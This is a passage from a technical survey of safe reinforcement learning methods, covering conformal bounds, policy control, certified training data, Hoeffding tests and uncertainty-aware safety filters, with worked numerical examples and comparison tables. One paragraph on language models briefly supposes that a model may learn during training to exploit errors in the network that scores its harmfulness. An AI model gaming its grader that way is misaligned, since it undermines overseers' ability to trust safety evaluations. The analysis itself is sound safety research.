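where β_T depends on the length of the episode and on Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian. If the radius is 0.8 m, β_T is 3 and no control changes by more than 0.1, the new radius is 1.1 m. Since the new plan also depends on the new radius, the paper derives conditions under which the two settle down.

The method also allows for an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter failure probability of α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is now the permitted chance of a bad set and n is the number of runs of each plan. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is positive only if n is at least 150. If the guarantee must cover 1,000 updates at once, the minimum rises only to 496.

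The Lipschitz constants are a greater difficulty. They limit how quickly small differences grow, and a difference that can grow by 5% per step can become 131 times larger in 100 steps. Contact with a pillar has no finite constant. The method also needs an initial radius that is known to be safe. The paper reports that its guarantees held in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. In both cases the plan is a fixed sequence of controls, so it is easy to measure how much the plan has changed. This would be much harder for a neural policy that reacts to its observations.

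### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reweights data from a safe policy to estimate the risk of a new one. This is possible because each policy's action probabilities are known exactly, even though the environment's response is not. Other methods make little use of this fact.

Suppose the safe policy passes pillars closely 10% of the time and widely 90% of the time. The new policy passes closely 60% of the time, six times as often. A close pass has a collision probability of 10% and a wide pass 1%, so the safe policy's risk is 1.9% and the new policy's is 6.4%, above the limit of 4%. The method caps the ratio between the new and safe policies' probabilities at β, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 2, the robot passes closely a third of the time, and its risk is exactly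 4%.

The method has to choose β from finite data. Estimating the risk for every β and taking the largest one that looks safe would favor estimates that are too low, as Prinster and colleagues point out, so the optimiser's curse applies here too. They instead start near the safe policy, raise β gradually, and stop before the conservatively adjusted risk estimate exceeds the limit.

The result is a finite-sample guarantee that the expected loss is at most α. This expectation averages over the random choice of calibration data, so an unlucky data set can still produce a policy whose expected loss exceeds α. The guarantee also requires that the environment stay the same and that the reference policy actually be safe. The new policy can't take actions that the reference policy never takes, because it can only assign each action a multiple of the reference policy's probability.

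The three applications are answering medical questions, choosing which data to label, and designing biological sequences. In sequence design, moderate risk control even improved the results, because the algorithm wasted fewer evaluations on sequences that couldn't be made. None of these applications involves a robot whose actions determine its later states. For a whole episode, the ratio would have to compare sequences of actions and would grow as quickly as the weights above.

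### Certifying recorded episodes

An offline agent has recorded episodes but no safe policy to run. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select episodes that are mostly safe and train a policy to imitate them. A network first learns to score episodes from pairs of short clips in which a labeller has marked the safer one. A labeller then checks 200 randomly drawn episodes and records only whether each exceeded the cost budget.

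The algorithm starts with the 15% of episodes that have the highest safety scores, which should include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. It tests whether more than 25% of that selection could be unsafe. With 30 labelled episodes, the selection passes if at most 4 exceeded the budget. If it passes, the algorithm tries a larger selection, and continues until one fails. It has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of episodes are unsafe. If the first selection fails, the algorithm returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

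This guarantee assumes nothing about the scoring network, but as Haroon and Fleming say, it covers the training set and not the policy. In their comparison, policies that imitated only recordings within the budget still exceeded it on three of the 15 tasks. Two of these were Swimmer, with an average cost of 37 against a budget of 20, and PointButton2, with 33 against 25. So keeping every training recording within the budget doesn't guarantee a safe policy, presumably because small imitation mistakes take the robot to states that the recordings don't contain.

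The policies met the cost budget on 12 of 15 tasks, including all four for which the algorithm issued a certificate and eight of the 11 for which it didn't. The certificate is thus a conservative sign that the data are good, and its absence is weak evidence about the policy. The experiments took their labels from the benchmark's own cost function, so the results don't reflect human labelling errors.

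### Testing the finished policy

The simplest repair ignores the critic. The engineer freezes the policy, runs it for n new episodes and averages their costs. If each episode's cost is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean cost ≤ measured mean cost + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039. If a robot crashes in 20 of the 1,000 episodes, its measured crash rate is 2.0%, and its true rate is at most 5.9% with 95% confidence. The bound requires no smoothness assumption, kernel or calibrated uncertainty. It also requires far less data than C-UCRL's visit counts do, because the test estimates only one number.

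For the running example, though, 1,000 episodes are too few. A budget of 25 collisions in 1,000 steps is a share of 0.025, which is less than the margin of 0.039, so the robot would fail the test even with no collisions. It would need about 2,400 episodes with no collisions, or about 15,000 if it averaged 15 per episode. Sharper bounds exist for rare events. If the cost is only whether the robot crashed, 1,000 episodes without a crash show that the crash rate is below 0.3%.

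The episodes must be independent and come from the environment in which the robot will work, and the policy must not change afterwards. An engineer who tests 20 policies and keeps one that passes must divide δ by 20, which raises the margin to 0.055. Every update requires a new test, so testing each of 1,000 updates would take a million episodes. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy than to training one.

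The main drawback of the test is that the policy must run before anyone knows whether it is safe. If a policy averages 27 collisions per episode, a test of 1,000 episodes correctly rejects it, but only after about 27,000 collisions. Engineers can run the test in a simulator, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator.

Testing on fresh data carries much less risk for language models, since developers can score a test answer without anyone acting on it. Suppose developers want a model's average harm score to stay below 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. They train it with a stricter limit of 0.05, to leave room for the test's margin of error, and then score its answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the average is 0.05, the upper bound on the true average is 0.089, so the model passes. A model whose true average is above 0.10 has at most a 5% chance of passing.

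Such a guarantee covers the average score on prompts like those in the test. If another network produces the scores, the guarantee doesn't account for that network's mistakes, which the language model may have learned to exploit during training. The guarantee also doesn't cover users who search for harmful answers, because they send different prompts. The pessimistic limit during training makes the model more likely to pass the test, but the guarantee comes entirely from the test.

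### Planning a way back to safety

A predictive safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes the original version. The filter looks for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed, and which ends in a terminal set, a region where a known controller keeps the robot safe. The robot takes that first action, and the filter plans again. If the filter finds no new plan, the robot can follow the rest of the old one into the terminal set. The known controller has a similar role to SOOPER's prior policy.

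The filter needs a model that predicts every state the robot might reach. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) used a neural ensemble for this, but didn't prevent the filter from planning through states where the ensemble was unreliable. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, add such a restriction in a filter called UPSi. Each of five networks predicts the next state and the size of its random variation. A state and action count as certain if

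noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance) ≥ ξ

on average over the components of the state. With ξ = 0.9, the networks' predictions may differ by at most a third of the noise, measured in standard deviations. The plan must stay inside this certain set.

UPSi therefore uses disagreement to decide where the robot may go, rather than adding it to the cost estimate as a margin. The scale of the disagreement still matters, but less than it does in an upper bound. The filter allows the networks to disagree more where there is more noise, such as near an erratic obstacle.

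Inside the certain set, UPSi surrounds the planned path with a tube that should contain every state the robot could reach, and requires the whole tube to satisfy the safety constraints. The theorem for the tube assumes smooth dynamics with known constants. It also assumes that, within the certain set, the networks' average prediction has no bias and their noise estimates are not too small. A state where all five networks make the same mistake still counts as certain.

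Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on a cart balancing a pole, and it contained all 100,000 simulated paths. But they trained the model on plenty of data, supplied the smoothness constants, and assumed that the states were in the certain set. The check therefore supports the calculation of the tube but not the claim that disagreement identifies the states where the model can be trusted.

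The version used for learning simplifies the tube and replaces hard constraints with large penalties. The paper says that these changes break the formal guarantee. The experimenters also chose ξ and the width of the tube by grid search, so the margins again depend on trial and error. On the drone, the tube is meant to contain 40% of the predicted outcomes for all 12 state components jointly, so the margin for any single angle is still about 3.2 standard deviations. On the pendulum, it is only about 1.6.

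The table compares UPSi with the 2024 filter over eight seeds per task. A failed search is a step where the filter found no acceptable plan.

| Task | Failed searches, 2024 filter | Failed searches, UPSi | Share of steps UPSi changed after training | Time per search, UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 11% to 52% | 0.04 to 0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 7.15% | 0.75% | 46% to 96% | 0.3 to 1.7 s |
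| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 81% to 100% | 10 to 26 s |

UPSi also had substantially fewer constraint violations during training, especially for the cart and the drone, with similar reward. This is good evidence that restricting plans to the certain set helps. But some violations remained, and ten seconds per action is too slow for a drone.

The fallback is also weaker than in the original design, because UPSi enlarges the terminal set during training and the known controller may not work everywhere in the larger set. If the filter keeps failing until the old plan runs out, the agent's own action goes through unchecked. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach with a learned filter that treats leaving the certain set as a failure, but it still relies on disagreement to define the set's boundary.

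### What each repair guarantees

| Repair | Guarantee | Main assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | On average over recorded states, one step ahead | New data come from the same distribution | Held-out steps after each round |
| Standard conformal bound | For a new episode, on average over episodes | Exchangeable episodes, so an unchanged policy | At least 19 episodes for a 95% bound |
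| Adaptive conformal bound | Share of misses, on average over time | The margin can grow without limit | Feedback after every step, including misses |
| Conformal bound enlarged before updates | Per policy, with high confidence | Known Lipschitz constants and a safe first radius | At least 150 runs per policy in the example |
| Cap on departure from a safe policy | Per policy, on average over calibration sets | Safe reference policy and unchanged environment | Recorded actions of the safe policy |
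| Certified training data | Share of unsafe episodes in the data, none for the policy | Randomly chosen episodes for labelling | 200 yes-or-no labels, plus clip comparisons |
| Hoeffding test | Mean cost of one fixed policy | Independent new episodes in the same environment | 1,000 episodes for a margin of 0.039 |
| Safety filter on an ensemble | Per state along each plan, lost in the practical version | Agreement between networks means accuracy, and known smoothness | 8,192 to 65,536 initial steps |
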